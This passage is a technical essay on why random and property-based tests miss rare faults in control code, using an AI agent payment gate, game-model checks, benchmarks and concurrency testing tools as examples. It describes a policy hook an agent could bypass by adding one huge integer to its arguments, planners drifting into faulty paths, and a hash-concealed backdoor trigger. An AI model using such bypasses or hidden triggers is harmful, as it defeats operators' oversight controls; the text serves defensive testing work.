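Theoretical computer scientists use the name "property testing" for a related problem, which Ronitt Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan introduced in the 1990s. The problem is to decide whether a huge object has a property or is far from having it, while reading as few of the object's entries as possible. An object is ε-far from a property if one would have to change more than a fraction ε of its entries to give it the property. A tester must accept any object that has the property and reject any ε-far object, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. It may give either answer for objects in between.

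This allowance makes the tests fast. To check that a list contains only zeros, a tester can read 300 random entries and reject if any is not zero. If more than 1% of the entries are wrong, the tester rejects with probability over 95%, whether the list has a thousand entries or a trillion. But a list of a million entries with a single 1 in it passes 99.97% of the time.

For other properties, the tester has to choose the check carefully. For example, a list might contain the numbers from 500,001 to 1,000,000 in order, followed by 1 to 500,000. It is far from sorted, since half its entries would have to change, but only one pair of neighbours is out of order. A tester who compares random neighbours would need about a million comparisons to find that pair. A better test picks a random entry and looks for its value by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range as if the list were sorted.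 Every search for a number in the second half of the list goes the wrong way at the first step, so the test detects the problem half the time.

If a gate fails on at least a fraction 3/N of the generator's draws, N property-based tests will distinguish it from a correct gate with 95% probability. A gate that mishandles only the amount 65,535 is wrong on one of 65,536 amounts, so the tests may miss it. In property testing theory, such a gate counts as close to correct because distance is the share of inputs that are wrong, regardless of how much damage each can do. But a safety invariant is false if even one violation is reachable.

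### From the test distribution to real use

Every bound so far concerns the test distribution, the probabilities with which the generator produces inputs. Operators care about the deployment distribution, the probabilities with which inputs occur in real use. Call these P and Q, and let T be the trigger region. The chance of failure in use is the sum of Q(x) over all inputs x in T. Writing Q(x) as P(x) × Q(x)/P(x), and replacing each ratio by the largest one that occurs anywhere, M, gives

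Q(T) ≤ M × P(T)

After N tests without a failure, the probability P(T) that the generator draws a failing input is at most 3/N with 95% confidence. The probability Q(T) of a failing input in use is then at most 3M/N, where M is the largest ratio of Q to P over all inputs. We need the largest ratio because we don't know which inputs fail. If some input occurs in use but the generator can never draw it, M is infinite and the bound is useless.

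Suppose a tester sends the gate 10,000 single requests, with amounts drawn evenly from 0 to 65,535. In use, 99.9% of requests have amounts spread evenly from 1 to 400, and the other 0.1% have the amount 65,535, which an agent uses to mean "no amount". Ordinary amounts are about 164 times as likely in use as in the test, and 65,535 is about 66 times as likely. M is therefore 164, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 4.9%. With fault A, the true rate is 0.1%, or 100 failures a day, and the 10,000 tests had an 86% chance of missing the fault.

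Now suppose an attacker sends only the value 65,535. M becomes 65,536 and 3M/N is almost 20, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. About 200,000 tests would have a 95% chance of including that value, but sequences are much harder to cover. If there are fifty possible commands and an attacker always sends the same sequence of ten, M is 50¹⁰, or nearly 10¹⁷.

A planner, meaning any program that searches for actions that achieve a goal, can have the same effect as a human attacker without any intent to cause harm. If the gate refuses an agent's payment, the agent may try other amounts and other orders of commands until one works. If only a faulty path lets the payment through, this search leads the agent towards the fault.

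One remedy is to draw part of the sample from real use. If a fraction λ of the tests comes from Q, then every input is at least λ times as likely in the test as in use, so M is at most 1/λ. If half of 10,000 tests come from Q, the bound on the failure rate in use is 0.06%. For the gate, the tests from Q could be command sequences recorded while capable agents tried to make payments. The bound would then hold for those agents and the requests they faced, but not for an attacker who behaves differently.

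### AI-written game models that passed a random check

Aguilar Martín (2026) measured this effect in games in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. An AI model reads a game's rules and some sample games, then writes a program that simulates the game. A planner uses the program to look ahead and choose moves. Before the planner can use it, the program must pass a check, or gate, by correctly predicting the result of every move in a number of randomly played games. Aguilar Martín notes that this is property-based testing with the true game as the reference.

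The check worked well for small games with complete rules. No program that passed it turned out to be badly wrong in the positions the planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared one passing program with the real game in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play.

The main experiment used a small chess-like game with an extra rule. If both generals are still on the board after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of the games between competent planners. The probability that a check on 40 random games includes none decided by this rule is (1 − 0.0253)^40, or 36%.

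Aguilar Martín hand-wrote a stand-in simulation, exact apart from the missing rule, to measure how much the omission weakens a planner. A planner using this simulation scored 0.404 against one using the true game, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as ½. When both planners used the true game, the score was 0.495. The difference of 0.091 comes from 4,800 games and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.117. Yet a program without the rule was correct in at least 98% of the positions its planner visited, because the rule matters in few positions.

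The programs that an AI model wrote did worse. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from the rules without the extra one. Nine passed the check, and each time the sample happened to contain no game that the missing rule decided. These nine scored 0.345 on average, compared with a fair score of 0.499. When the model received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471.

Aguilar Martín summarises the danger as

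harm = cost × (1 − rarity)^N

"Rarity" is the probability that a random game triggers the rule, so a rarer rule has a lower value. The second factor is the miss probability from the start of this section, which is exact for independent random games. The drop in the planner's score when the program lacks the rule has to be measured. The next table gives the expected loss in score for a drop of 0.12, a round figure within the range the experiments produced.

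| Random games the rule decides | Check on 20 games | 40 games | 80 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 5.6% | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 2.5% | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| 1.1% | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| 0.7% | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.070 |

Omitting a rule that random games often trigger does almost no harm, because the check catches the omission. Once a rule is rare enough to escape the check, the harm from omitting it levels off near its maximum. Serious harm therefore requires a rule that is rare in random play but important in competent play, and Aguilar Martín chose the extra rule for that reason. None of the five other rules tried in Connect Four had both properties, because random players also reached the situations that a planner could force.

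The law assumes that a program will include any rule that shows up in its sample, but the AI models didn't learn the missing rule from examples. All 120 programs in one series lacked it, although most of the samples contained games that the rule decided. Larger samples exposed the omission more often, but only adding the rule to the instructions fixed it. Newer models may learn better from examples, but the miss probability would stay the same because it depends only on the sample.

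Aguilar Martín then built a more extreme case by hand, a game called Beacon. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and must make eight moves. Only one option at each move is safe, and which one depends on the player's type. A wrong move loses at once. Players who survive guess each other's type, which their moves have revealed. Two competent players always reach the guess, but two random players reach it once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) games.

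The program under test was also hand-built. It inferred the opponent's type correctly until the final guess, and then reversed it. A check on 2,000 random games compared 8,156 of its conclusions with the truth and found no mismatch. A check of this size would miss the error 97% of the time. The planner that used the program then lost all 1,200 of its games, but with a correct program it would have drawn them all. The 3/N bound still held, since it limited the share of random games that reach the error to 0.15%, and the actual share was 0.0015%. But competent play reached the error every time, which is 65,536 times as often as random play (M = 65,536), so the bound for real use was above 100% and ruled nothing out.

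Beacon proves that a failure this complete is possible, but not that it is common. In Leduc poker, a small existing game, the random check covered nearly everything that good players rely on. After 8,000 random games without an error, the general bound limits errors to 0.037% of random games, but Leduc's worst-case ratio of 6,561 pushes the limit for an arbitrary player above 100%, so it guarantees nothing about that player. If half of the games came from a competent reference player, the same number of error-free games would limit errors to 0.075% of that player's games. This holds only if the program was finished before anyone drew the sample, not if an AI model revised it until it passed.

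In Beacon, Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that used the true rules. That game reached the final guess, and the check found 4 mismatches in 8,190 comparisons and rejected the program. A search that explored the deepest positions first, without any model of how good players behave, also found the error, after 17 positions. Beacon suits such a search unusually well because every wrong move ends the game, which leaves only one path to follow. In most games the number of open paths can grow exponentially with depth, and a search that stops early without finding an error proves nothing about the positions it didn't reach.

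## Failures that need rare values, long sequences or combinations

Random play in Beacon almost never reached the error because both players first had to find eight safe moves. Faults in ordinary code can also depend on conditions that random inputs rarely meet. For each kind of condition, we can calculate the probability p that one test meets it, and finding the fault with 95% probability then takes about 3/p tests, as before.

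### One special value

Some code fails on exactly one value. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of the warship USS Yorktown, where a zero in one database field led to a division by zero that crashed the local network and disabled the ship. For a fault like this, p is the probability g(v) that the generator draws the failing value v. If it draws uniformly from K values, p = 1/K.

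Fault A in the payment gate depends on a rare value, because the gate skips its limit only when the amount is 65,535. If the generator draws amounts uniformly from all 32-bit numbers, the probability p that a draw triggers the fault is 2⁻³², or 1 in 4.3 billion. Detecting the fault with 95% probability then takes about 13 billion draws, or 15 days at 10,000 draws a second. If the amounts run only from 0 to 65,535, it takes about 196,000 draws, or 20 seconds.

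### Values outside the generator's range

The smaller range makes fault A much easier to find, but it also rules out every fault that needs a larger amount. Suppose the code fails on all values from t upwards, and the generator draws uniformly from 0 to U. Then

p = (U − t + 1) / (U + 1) if U ≥ t, and p = 0 otherwise

When p is zero, running more tests is pointless. Extending the range can help immediately, because the region beyond a boundary is often huge.

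The skipped policy check that Shaw found is an example. The governance system, Oathpost, checks calls in four places, and the faulty one was a hook, a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call. The hook is supposed to check with a central service, the policy decision point, whether the policy allows the call. In Shaw's example, the policy lets an agent request at most 100 search results. The hook measured the size of a call's arguments by writing them out in JSON, a common text format for data. The library it used rejects integers of 2⁵³ or more, because the usual number format can't represent every integer above that exactly. The hook treated any error from the library as "input too large" and never sent the call to the decision point.

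Five test cases set the number of search results to such an integer, for example 2⁵³ or 10³⁰. At the other three places, the decision point received the call, refused it and recorded the refusal. Shaw then ran the hook alone with a fake decision point that would have refused everything. In a session that fails open, which is Oathpost's default, the hook gave no verdict, so the coding agent's own permission settings determined whether the call ran. An agent could therefore bypass the policy on any call by adding one large integer to the call's arguments.

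With a cap of 100, a tester might reasonably draw numbers from 0 to 1,000 and would never find this defect. Uniform draws from all signed 64-bit integers would find it almost at once, because 99.9% of them are large enough. Shaw instead took the 1,360 cases from a systematic grid of inputs that JSON programs handle in different ways, such as very large integers, negative zero and look-alike characters. The grid found the defect because Shaw already knew that large integers cause trouble in JSON. The study covers only one system, which Shaw also built, so it doesn't show how common such defects are elsewhere.

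### Two values that must match

Some faults appear only when two input values are equal. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sorting function that loses any element equal to the one it is comparing with the rest. The function works on every list without duplicates.

If a generator draws two values independently, they match with probability Σ g(v)², which is 1/K for K equally likely values. Among n values there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability of at least one match is

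p ≈ n(n − 1) / 2K

as long as the result is small. Ten values between 0 and 65,535 contain a duplicate about once in 1,500 tests. With 32-bit values, it happens once in 95 million.

Much of what control code does is compare values, such as the request a person approved and the request the agent now wants to release. A generator that draws each identifier independently will mostly test how the code handles mismatches. Since March 2025, Hypothesis has repeated parts of nested data more often, because such repetition tends to uncover interesting behaviour.

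### Several conditions at once

If a fault needs k independent conditions, their probabilities multiply:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Three conditions that each hold in one test out of a hundred hold together in one out of a million.

Even fault A needs more than one condition in a realistic test. The figure of 196,000 draws assumes that the test pays every amount it draws. The stateful test described earlier draws ten amounts and a list of commands, and the fault appears only if the list submits, approves and releases the request with the special amount, in that order. A random list of twenty commands completes this sequence for a given request about 0.7% of the time. The probability that a test exposes fault A is therefore at most 10 × 1/65,536 × 0.007, or about 1 in 930,000, and a 95% chance of detecting it requires at least 2.8 million tests. Cancellations and halts that interrupt the sequence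 lower the probability further.

Combinatorial testing, also called t-way testing, covers combinations of input values systematically rather than by chance. The tester chooses a few values for each input. A tool then builds a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t inputs occurs at least once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a word processor with ten formatting options that are each on or off. There are 1,024 possible settings, but 13 tests are enough to cover all eight combinations of any three options, because each test covers 120 triples of options at once.

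The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t inputs grows roughly as vᵗ log n, where n is the number of inputs and v is the number of values each can take. It therefore grows much faster with v and t than with n. For twenty inputs with ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering all 4-way combinations may take 20,000 tests, compared with 10²⁰ to cover every combination of all twenty inputs.

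Random tests that use the same ten values per input do almost as well as the covering array. Each random test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a given 4-way combination, so 20,000 random tests have an 86% chance of including it. The covering array raises this to 100%, but most of the gain comes from reducing each input to ten values, which assumes that the values left out behave like the ones chosen.

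### How many conditions real failures need

Whether t-way testing is enough depends on how many conditions real failures involve. Kuhn and colleagues compared several kinds of software:

- In recalled medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of 109 flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions.
- In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six.
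- In a NASA system for scientific data, with 329 error reports, a single value triggered 67% of failures. NIST puts the share at 93% for up to two values and 98% for up to three.

By 2009, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) had still not seen a failure that needed seven conditions.

These data come from failures that someone noticed and described well enough to analyse. The medical study excluded 233 of 342 recalls because their records contained too little information. A fault that needs ten unusual conditions would rarely occur in ordinary use and so would rarely enter such a database, even if an attacker could trigger it at will. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing of Industrial Embedded Software Applications* (2020) examined train-control software and concluded that failures may involve more conditions than earlier studies suggested, so 4-way tests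 might not give reasonable assurance. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls 4-way to 6-way testing "effectively exhaustive", but adds that it can't guarantee finding every defect.

The number of conditions also doesn't measure how rare each one is. Fault A needs only one condition on the amount. A t-way test finds it if the tester chose 65,535 as one of the amounts and misses it otherwise, whatever the value of t. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo make their strongest claim only for software whose inputs have few possible values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events, and neither is true of the payment gate.

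### A specific order of operations

Suppose a fault needs k particular commands in direct succession. In a test with L commands, this run can start at L − k + 1 positions. If there are c equally likely commands and m different runs trigger the fault, then

p ≈ m(L − k + 1) / cᵏ

as long as the result is small. For fault B (approve, cancel and resubmit of the same request), k = 3, c = 50 and m = 10, which gives the 1 in 12,500 per starting position calculated earlier. A sequence of 20 commands has 18 starting positions, which gives 1 in 694. Hypothesis runs 100 inputs per test by default, and 100 such sequences find the fault only about 13% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 2,100 sequences.

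Each additional command required in the run makes the fault about fifty times rarer. If a submit of the same request also had to come directly before the approve, only one sequence in 37,000 would trigger the fault. Fault B is hard to find because its commands must directly follow one another. If other commands could come between them, about 7% of random sequences would contain the three commands in the right order, and 100 sequences would almost certainly be enough to find the fault.

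Longer sequences give a failing series of commands more places to start, and they can reveal faults that shorter ones can't. A test with 20 commands can't find a fault that needs more, such as a list of pending requests that overflows at its thousandth entry. But if a halt comes early in a long sequence, it blocks every later payment, and the rest of the test checks little besides invariant 2.

Real payment systems have far more than ten possible identifiers. If each command draws its identifier at random from 2³² values, the second and third commands must match the first by chance to trigger the fault. The probability per starting position falls to (1/5)³ × 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 1 in 2 × 10²¹. At 10,000 sequences a second, reaching a 95% chance of detecting the fault would take more than a billion years. An agent that remembers which request it is working on could trigger the same fault in three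 calls.

### Planted bugs that AI models missed

*PBT-Bench* measures how well AI models write tests for faults like these. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that generic random inputs would almost never trigger. An AI agent received a faulty library and its documentation, and had to write property-based tests with 200 inputs each. A test counted as finding a bug if it failed on the faulty library and passed after the researchers removed only that bug.

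| Level | What triggers the bug | Bugs | Found by eight models on average | Found by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most one special condition on the input | 87 | 66% | 88% |
| 2 | Several conditions at once | 184 | 60% | 83% |
| 3 | A relation between several calls or several runs | 94 | 51% | 76% |

Among the eight models in the main experiment, overall recall ranged from 42.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 83.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8, added later, reached 81.2%. Stronger models have come out since. The problems were also deliberately difficult, because the researchers removed or redesigned any problem on which two reference models both found every bug.

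The researchers classified 160 of the misses, 20 for each of the eight models. In 31%, the test discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug. For example, one library mishandled duplicate values, but the test discarded every input in which the two values were equal. In another 31%, the generator drew from the wrong range. One test drew text without control characters, although the bug affected only those. Another drew arbitrary integers as cache expiry times, which made the critical seconds extremely unlikely. In a further 21%, the test's expected result was wrong.

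Some misses were due to chance. For one bug in a finite-field arithmetic library, a model wrote a suitable generator, but only some random seeds produced a triggering polynomial within 200 inputs. A larger input budget would make such misses less likely, but it wouldn't help a test that discards every triggering input.

There were two bugs that no model found reliably, meaning in at least two of its three runs. One appears only when a configuration file splits a table into three or more sections, with other tables in between. The other is in a library for two-way dictionaries, where updating one dictionary with another replaced the old contents instead of adding to them. About 70% of generated inputs trigger this bug once a test makes that kind of update, but the agents rarely tried it.

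Different models, and the same model given different instructions, missed different bugs. The best combination of model and instructions reliably found 317 of the 365 bugs, and all sixteen combinations in the main experiment together found 363. Instructions made a large difference for Opus 4.8. When the researchers asked only for a failing test and didn't mention property-based testing, its recall was 39.3%, because it usually stopped after exposing one bug. An operator using AI to write tests for control code should ask for tests of the whole specification, preferably from more than one model.

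### What the author of a better generator must know

Defenders of random testing can reply that these failures come from particular generators and that better ones would close the gaps. There is good evidence for this. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) reports that well-designed generators can outperform weaker ones even when the weaker ones are helped by feedback-guided fuzzing. In the payment gate example, the improvement can be large. If one amount in twenty is 65,535, a test that pays every amount has a 95% chance of finding fault A within 59 draws. The generator described earlier that often reuses the previous command's request raises the chance of finding fault B in 100 sequences from 13% to about 99%.

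These improvements depend on knowing something about where the fault might be:

| What the failure needs | Change to the generator | What its author must know |
|---|---|---|
| One special value | Draw that value often | Which values the code might treat specially |
| A value beyond a boundary | Extend the range | That some component has a limit there |
| Two equal values | Reuse earlier values | Which values the code compares |
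| Several conditions | Cover combinations of a few chosen values | Which inputs and values matter |
| A specific order | Favour related commands | Which operations affect one another |

Tools can supply part of this knowledge. Since April 2025, Hypothesis has searched the program's source code for constants and sometimes used them as inputs. If the number 65,535 appears in the gate's code, a test could soon try it. If the gate computes the value, or an outside library uses it to mark a missing amount, the search might not find it. Hypothesis also draws from a list of strings that are likely to find bugs, such as "None" and "Infinity", because there are too many possible strings for uniform sampling to work well. Such lists help with common programming mistakes, but not with a rule that exists in only one system.

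Choosing the probabilities is itself difficult because a generator may contain many random choices that interact. *Tuning Random Generators* (2025) describes tuning them by hand as tedious and presents a system that learns them from a stated objective. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* lets testers prove facts about a generator, such as that a certain feature appears with at least a given probability. A tester could prove that at least one sequence in 30 approves, cancels and resubmits the same request in direct succession, but only after suspecting that this order matters.

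### A condition chosen to be unguessable

Accidental faults often leave clues, such as a number at the limit of its format or two operations that change the same record. Someone who plants a fault can avoid leaving such clues. Suppose every payment carries a short reference text, and a dishonest programmer makes the gate release any payment whose reference contains a secret, randomly chosen 128-bit number. A test generator would have to produce that one value out of 2¹²⁸. At a billion tests a second, it would need about 3 × 10²² years to have a 95% chance of finding it. Experience with typical bugs doesn't help, because every number is equally plausible.

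No practical generator will find this condition without information from the code. If the secret number appears in the source, a tool that collects constants could try it within minutes. The programmer can prevent this by storing only a cryptographic hash of the number, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The gate hashes each reference and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who reads the code still can't work out the number, but they can see the comparison and ask why a payment gate needs it. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs has no reason to ask, because the gate behaves correctly on every input the tests draw.

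## Failures that depend on timing, crashes and retries

The stateful test described earlier can't expose fault C, whatever commands it draws. In fault C, the gate checks the halt flag in one step and sends the payment in another. The test waits for each command to finish before it sends the next, so a halt never arrives between the check and the payment.

A gate in real use handles several commands at once by running them in threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on one processor or run at the same time on several. The operating system's scheduler determines the order in which the steps of different threads happen, called an interleaving, so a generator that draws only amounts and commands cannot control it.

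### Four timing failures in the gate

In a race, the result depends on which thread reaches a step first. Suppose the gate checked the spending limit and updated its total in separate steps. Two threads, each handling a payment of 600, could both read a total of 0 and approve their payments. Together they would pay 1,200 and break invariant 1.

Fault C is a race condition that security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The gate checks a fact, the fact changes, and the gate then acts on the outdated result.

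A retry can repeat an effect. If the provider pays 600 but its reply gets lost, or the gate crashes before recording the payment, the gate may treat the payment as failed and send it again. The provider has then paid 1,200, while the gate's total is 600. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries so that the provider can detect a request it has already carried out.

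An effect can also complete after cancellation, like the queued hotel payment described earlier. A test of the gate can't expose this failure if its fake provider pays instantly, because no payment is ever waiting when someone cancels the approval.

### Why repeated runs miss fault C

Call the release thread's two steps "check" and "send", and the other thread's step "halt". There are three possible orders:

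- halt, check, send: the gate refuses the payment;
- check, send, halt: the payment leaves before the halt, which is allowed;
- check, halt, send: the payment leaves after the halt and breaks invariant 2.

Far fewer than one run in three will fail, even though one of the three possible orders is wrong. If the gap between check and send lasts 10 microseconds and the halt comes at a random moment in a one-second test, each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 300,000 runs, which take three and a half days if run back to back.

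Even this may be optimistic, because repeated runs on the same machine tend to follow similar schedules. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues measured this in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010), using a queue shared by two threads. They marked twenty events in its code, which gave 168 possible orderings of one event from each thread. Stress testing, which runs the program repeatedly under heavy load, covered at most 20% of these orderings and reached no new ones after 8,192 runs.

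*SysPro* (2026) reports a similar result for known bugs that involve several processes. Running the faulty programs together for up to two hours per bug reproduced none of the 19 bugs. The paper's tool, which uses the bug reports to control the order of events, reproduced 18.

### Random priorities

A tester can control the schedule and choose it at random, but the obvious method, flipping a coin before every step to pick which thread runs, works badly. Suppose the release thread checks the flag in its twentieth step and the halt is the other thread's first step. To place the halt right after the check, the scheduler must pick the release thread twenty times in a row and then the other thread. The probability of this is 1 in 2²¹, or about 1 in 2 million.

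Burckhardt and colleagues make far fewer random choices. They define the depth d of a concurrency bug as the smallest number of ordering constraints that is enough to trigger it. Fault C has depth 2, because the halt must come after the check and before the send. For a program with at most n threads and k steps in total, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give the n threads different priorities at random, and reserve d − 1 still lower priorities for later.
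2. Pick d − 1 of the k steps at random as change points, and assign one of the reserved priorities to each.
3. At every step, run only the thread with the highest priority among those that aren't waiting for something.
4. When a thread executes a change point, lower its priority to the reserved value.

Each run finds a given bug of depth d with probability at least

1 / (n × k^(d−1))

For fault C, take n = 2, k = 1,000 and d = 2. The release thread has the higher priority with probability 1/2, and the single change point falls on the check with probability 1/1,000. If both happen, the release thread drops to the lowest priority, the other thread sets the halt flag, and the release thread resumes and sends the payment. Each run therefore finds the fault with probability 1/2,000, and reaching a 95% chance of finding it takes about 6,000 runs, or one minute at 100 runs a second.

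This guarantee is stronger than the 3/N bound, which only limits the failure rate. If every bug of depth 2 shows up on average at least once in 2,000 runs, then 6,000 clean runs are evidence that this input triggers no such bug.

The next table gives the share of runs that found each of six known bugs. The stress tests and the random-priority tests each ran a million times.

| Program | Depth | Stress testing | Random delays | Random priorities | Guaranteed minimum |
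|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splash-FFT | 1 | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Splash-LU | 1 | 7% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| Splash-Barnes | 1 | 0.74% | 1.01% | 49.16% | 50% |
| Pbzip2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70.1% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad | 2 | 0 | 0 | 16.4% | 0.002% |

Stress testing missed half of the bugs. By the 3/N rule, a million clean runs of Dryad limit its failure rate to 0.0003%, but only under the schedules that stress testing tends to produce. When the scheduler gave threads random priorities, about one Dryad run in six failed. The detection rate for the Barnes bug was slightly below the guarantee because the implemented scheduler sometimes departs from the algorithm to stop a thread waiting in a loop from blocking the others forever.

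The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The tester has already supplied an input that can trigger the bug. If only 1% of generated tests run a halt at the same time as a release that would otherwise succeed, fault C needs about 600,000 runs instead of 6,000.
- n and k are at least as large as the real numbers of threads and steps.
- The scheduler controls every step that matters. It can't control a payment provider's server.
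- The test notices the violation when it happens.
- The depth is small. Each further constraint divides the guaranteed probability by k, so a bug of depth 3 in the same program might appear only once in 2 million runs.

Burckhardt and colleagues consider very deep bugs practically impossible in ordinary software, though someone could plant one on purpose.

### Fray

Controlled scheduling was slow to reach everyday Java testing because earlier tools couldn't run most real programs. *Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform that can. Fray adds locks around the operations that a program's threads use to coordinate, and opens them for one thread at a time in an order that a search algorithm chooses. The program keeps its own locks, and developers don't have to rewrite it.

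The researchers compared Fray with two older tools on 53 programs with known concurrency bugs, allowing ten minutes per program. Using simple random scheduling, Fray found 46 of the bugs. Java PathFinder, which simulates the machine that Java programs run on, found 27, and rr, a record-and-replay tool for Linux, found 26.

They then ran 2,664 existing tests from three mature projects: Kafka Streams, Lucene and Guava. Developers run these tests regularly and expect them to pass. Java PathFinder couldn't run any of them, and rr made five fail. Fray made 291 fail with simple random scheduling, 323 with the random-priority algorithm at d = 3, and 363 with a newer method called partial-order sampling. Many failures had the same cause, and the researchers reported 18 distinct bugs, 16 of which developers had confirmed by the time of the paper.

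One of the Kafka bugs closely resembles fault C. When a thread closes a data stream, it first checks that the stream isn't already closed and then changes its state in a separate step. If a second thread finishes closing the stream between those two steps, the program fails. The bug had been there for about four years. The developers already had tests that supplied the input needed to trigger it, but the threads never ran with the right timing. Among Fray's algorithms, only partial-order sampling found the bug within ten minutes.

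Fray also produces schedules that may almost never occur in practice. Of the 363 failures, 204 involved timed waits, such as when one thread sleeps for ten seconds and another makes no progress during that time. Java's rules permit this, but some developers didn't want to fix such cases.

Fray can miss bugs when threads access the same variable without coordination. It also can't reorder coroutines, which are tasks that take turns within a single thread. A payment gate built from coroutines could still have fault C if it paused between the check and the send, but Fray would treat it as a program with one thread and nothing to reorder.

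### Simulated clocks, networks and crashes

Random scheduling doesn't crash the gate or lose a provider's reply. Deterministic simulation testing covers such events by replacing the real clock, network and disk with simulated ones, and drawing every delay and failure from a single random seed. *Model-based Testing of Practical Distributed Systems in Actor Model* (2025) describes the basic loop, which for the gate could look like this:

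1. Create the gate, the provider and the users inside one thread, with a list of pending events.
2. Pick a pending event, such as the arrival of a command or a reply, and let its recipient process it. Any messages the recipient sends become new pending events.
3. Occasionally drop or delay a message, or crash the gate and restart it from its saved records.
4. Check the invariants, then return to step 2.

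Since nothing depends on real timing, the same seed and the same version of the code repeat a failing run exactly.

If the simulator crashes the gate after any given step with probability 1 in 1,000, and a typical test makes five payments, about one test in 200 has a crash between sending a payment and recording it. If the restarted gate sends such payments again without an idempotency key, running around 600 tests gives a 95% chance of finding the fault. The test must compare the provider's record with the expected payments, because checking only the limit of 1,000 would miss a payment of 300 made twice.

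This simulation could still miss fault C. If the gate checks the flag and sends the payment while processing a single event, the simulator cannot insert a halt between the two. The tester has to make the check and the payment separate events or combine the simulation with controlled scheduling.

Database developers have used the method extensively. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes running a whole cluster of database servers inside one single-threaded process. The developers estimate that they have run the equivalent of roughly a trillion CPU-hours of simulation, a figure that measures how much testing they did rather than how many faults remain.

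TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, is tested with a simulator called VOPR. At every tick of the simulated clock, VOPR may crash or restart a server, drop a network packet, or corrupt data as the server reads or writes it, according to TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* (2023). TigerBeetle's *Deterministic Simulation Testing* says that one minute in the simulator is equivalent to days of real-world testing.

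A simulator can inject every kind of crash and still miss a bug because it doesn't generate the input that triggers it. Jepsen, which tests distributed databases independently, found such a bug in how TigerBeetle answers queries, and described it in *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*. The report found no sign that the database's replication design had broken its central guarantee about the order of transactions, according to TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026). TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains that only two of about 20 internal random testers, one of them VOPR, ran the kind of queries that could expose the bug, and both missed it because of how they generated those queries.

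A simulator's model of time can also affect test results. *Time Semantics and Liveness Artifacts in Adversarial Consensus Simulation* (2026) ran the same protocol, network model and seed with two kinds of simulated clock. One advanced the protocol's time whenever an event was scheduled, and the other kept scheduling separate from the protocol's time. This difference alone changed how the simulated servers chose and kept a leader. In a simulation of the payment gate, a similar choice could determine whether an approval expires before its payment goes out.

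### Stale checks in AI agents

AI agents make the gap between check and use much longer, because the model may run for seconds between reading a fact and acting on it. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only two papers on this problem.

In the earlier study, *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 multi-step tasks, such as managing bank accounts and calendars, and judged that 56 relied on information that could change before the agent used it. That figure counts tasks where such a failure was possible, whether or not it occurred. In one test environment, combining pairs of tool calls into single operations cut the average gap between checking information and using it from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

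*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that changed while the agents worked. In one case, the agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price then rose from $500 to $700. All ten agents acted on outdated information in every case that involved changing data or an expiring code. Three agents avoided errors when only the layout moved, because they selected page elements directly instead of clicking on screen positions.

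Telling one of the agents to watch for changes made no measurable difference. Automatically checking the page just before each action reduced the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds, and the agent then made no such errors in ten runs of each of 14 cases. But runs of the same case aren't independent. Even if the 14 cases were a random sample, finding no errors in them would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 19%. A page can also still change during the remaining 0.13 seconds.

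The danger of a short gap between a check and a write depends on who controls the timing. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using a real database and operations such as granting a role or deleting a file. The code under test read a record, checked it, and then wrote the change separately. When the researchers forced another change into the gap, 45.5% of all trials ended in an unsafe write. In the remaining trials, the other change was harmless or there was none, so the check failed every time it was needed. With up to 16 other programs writing at random times, the same code made unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. A test with natural timing would suggest that this code is nearly safe, but someone who can choose the moment could make it fail reliably.

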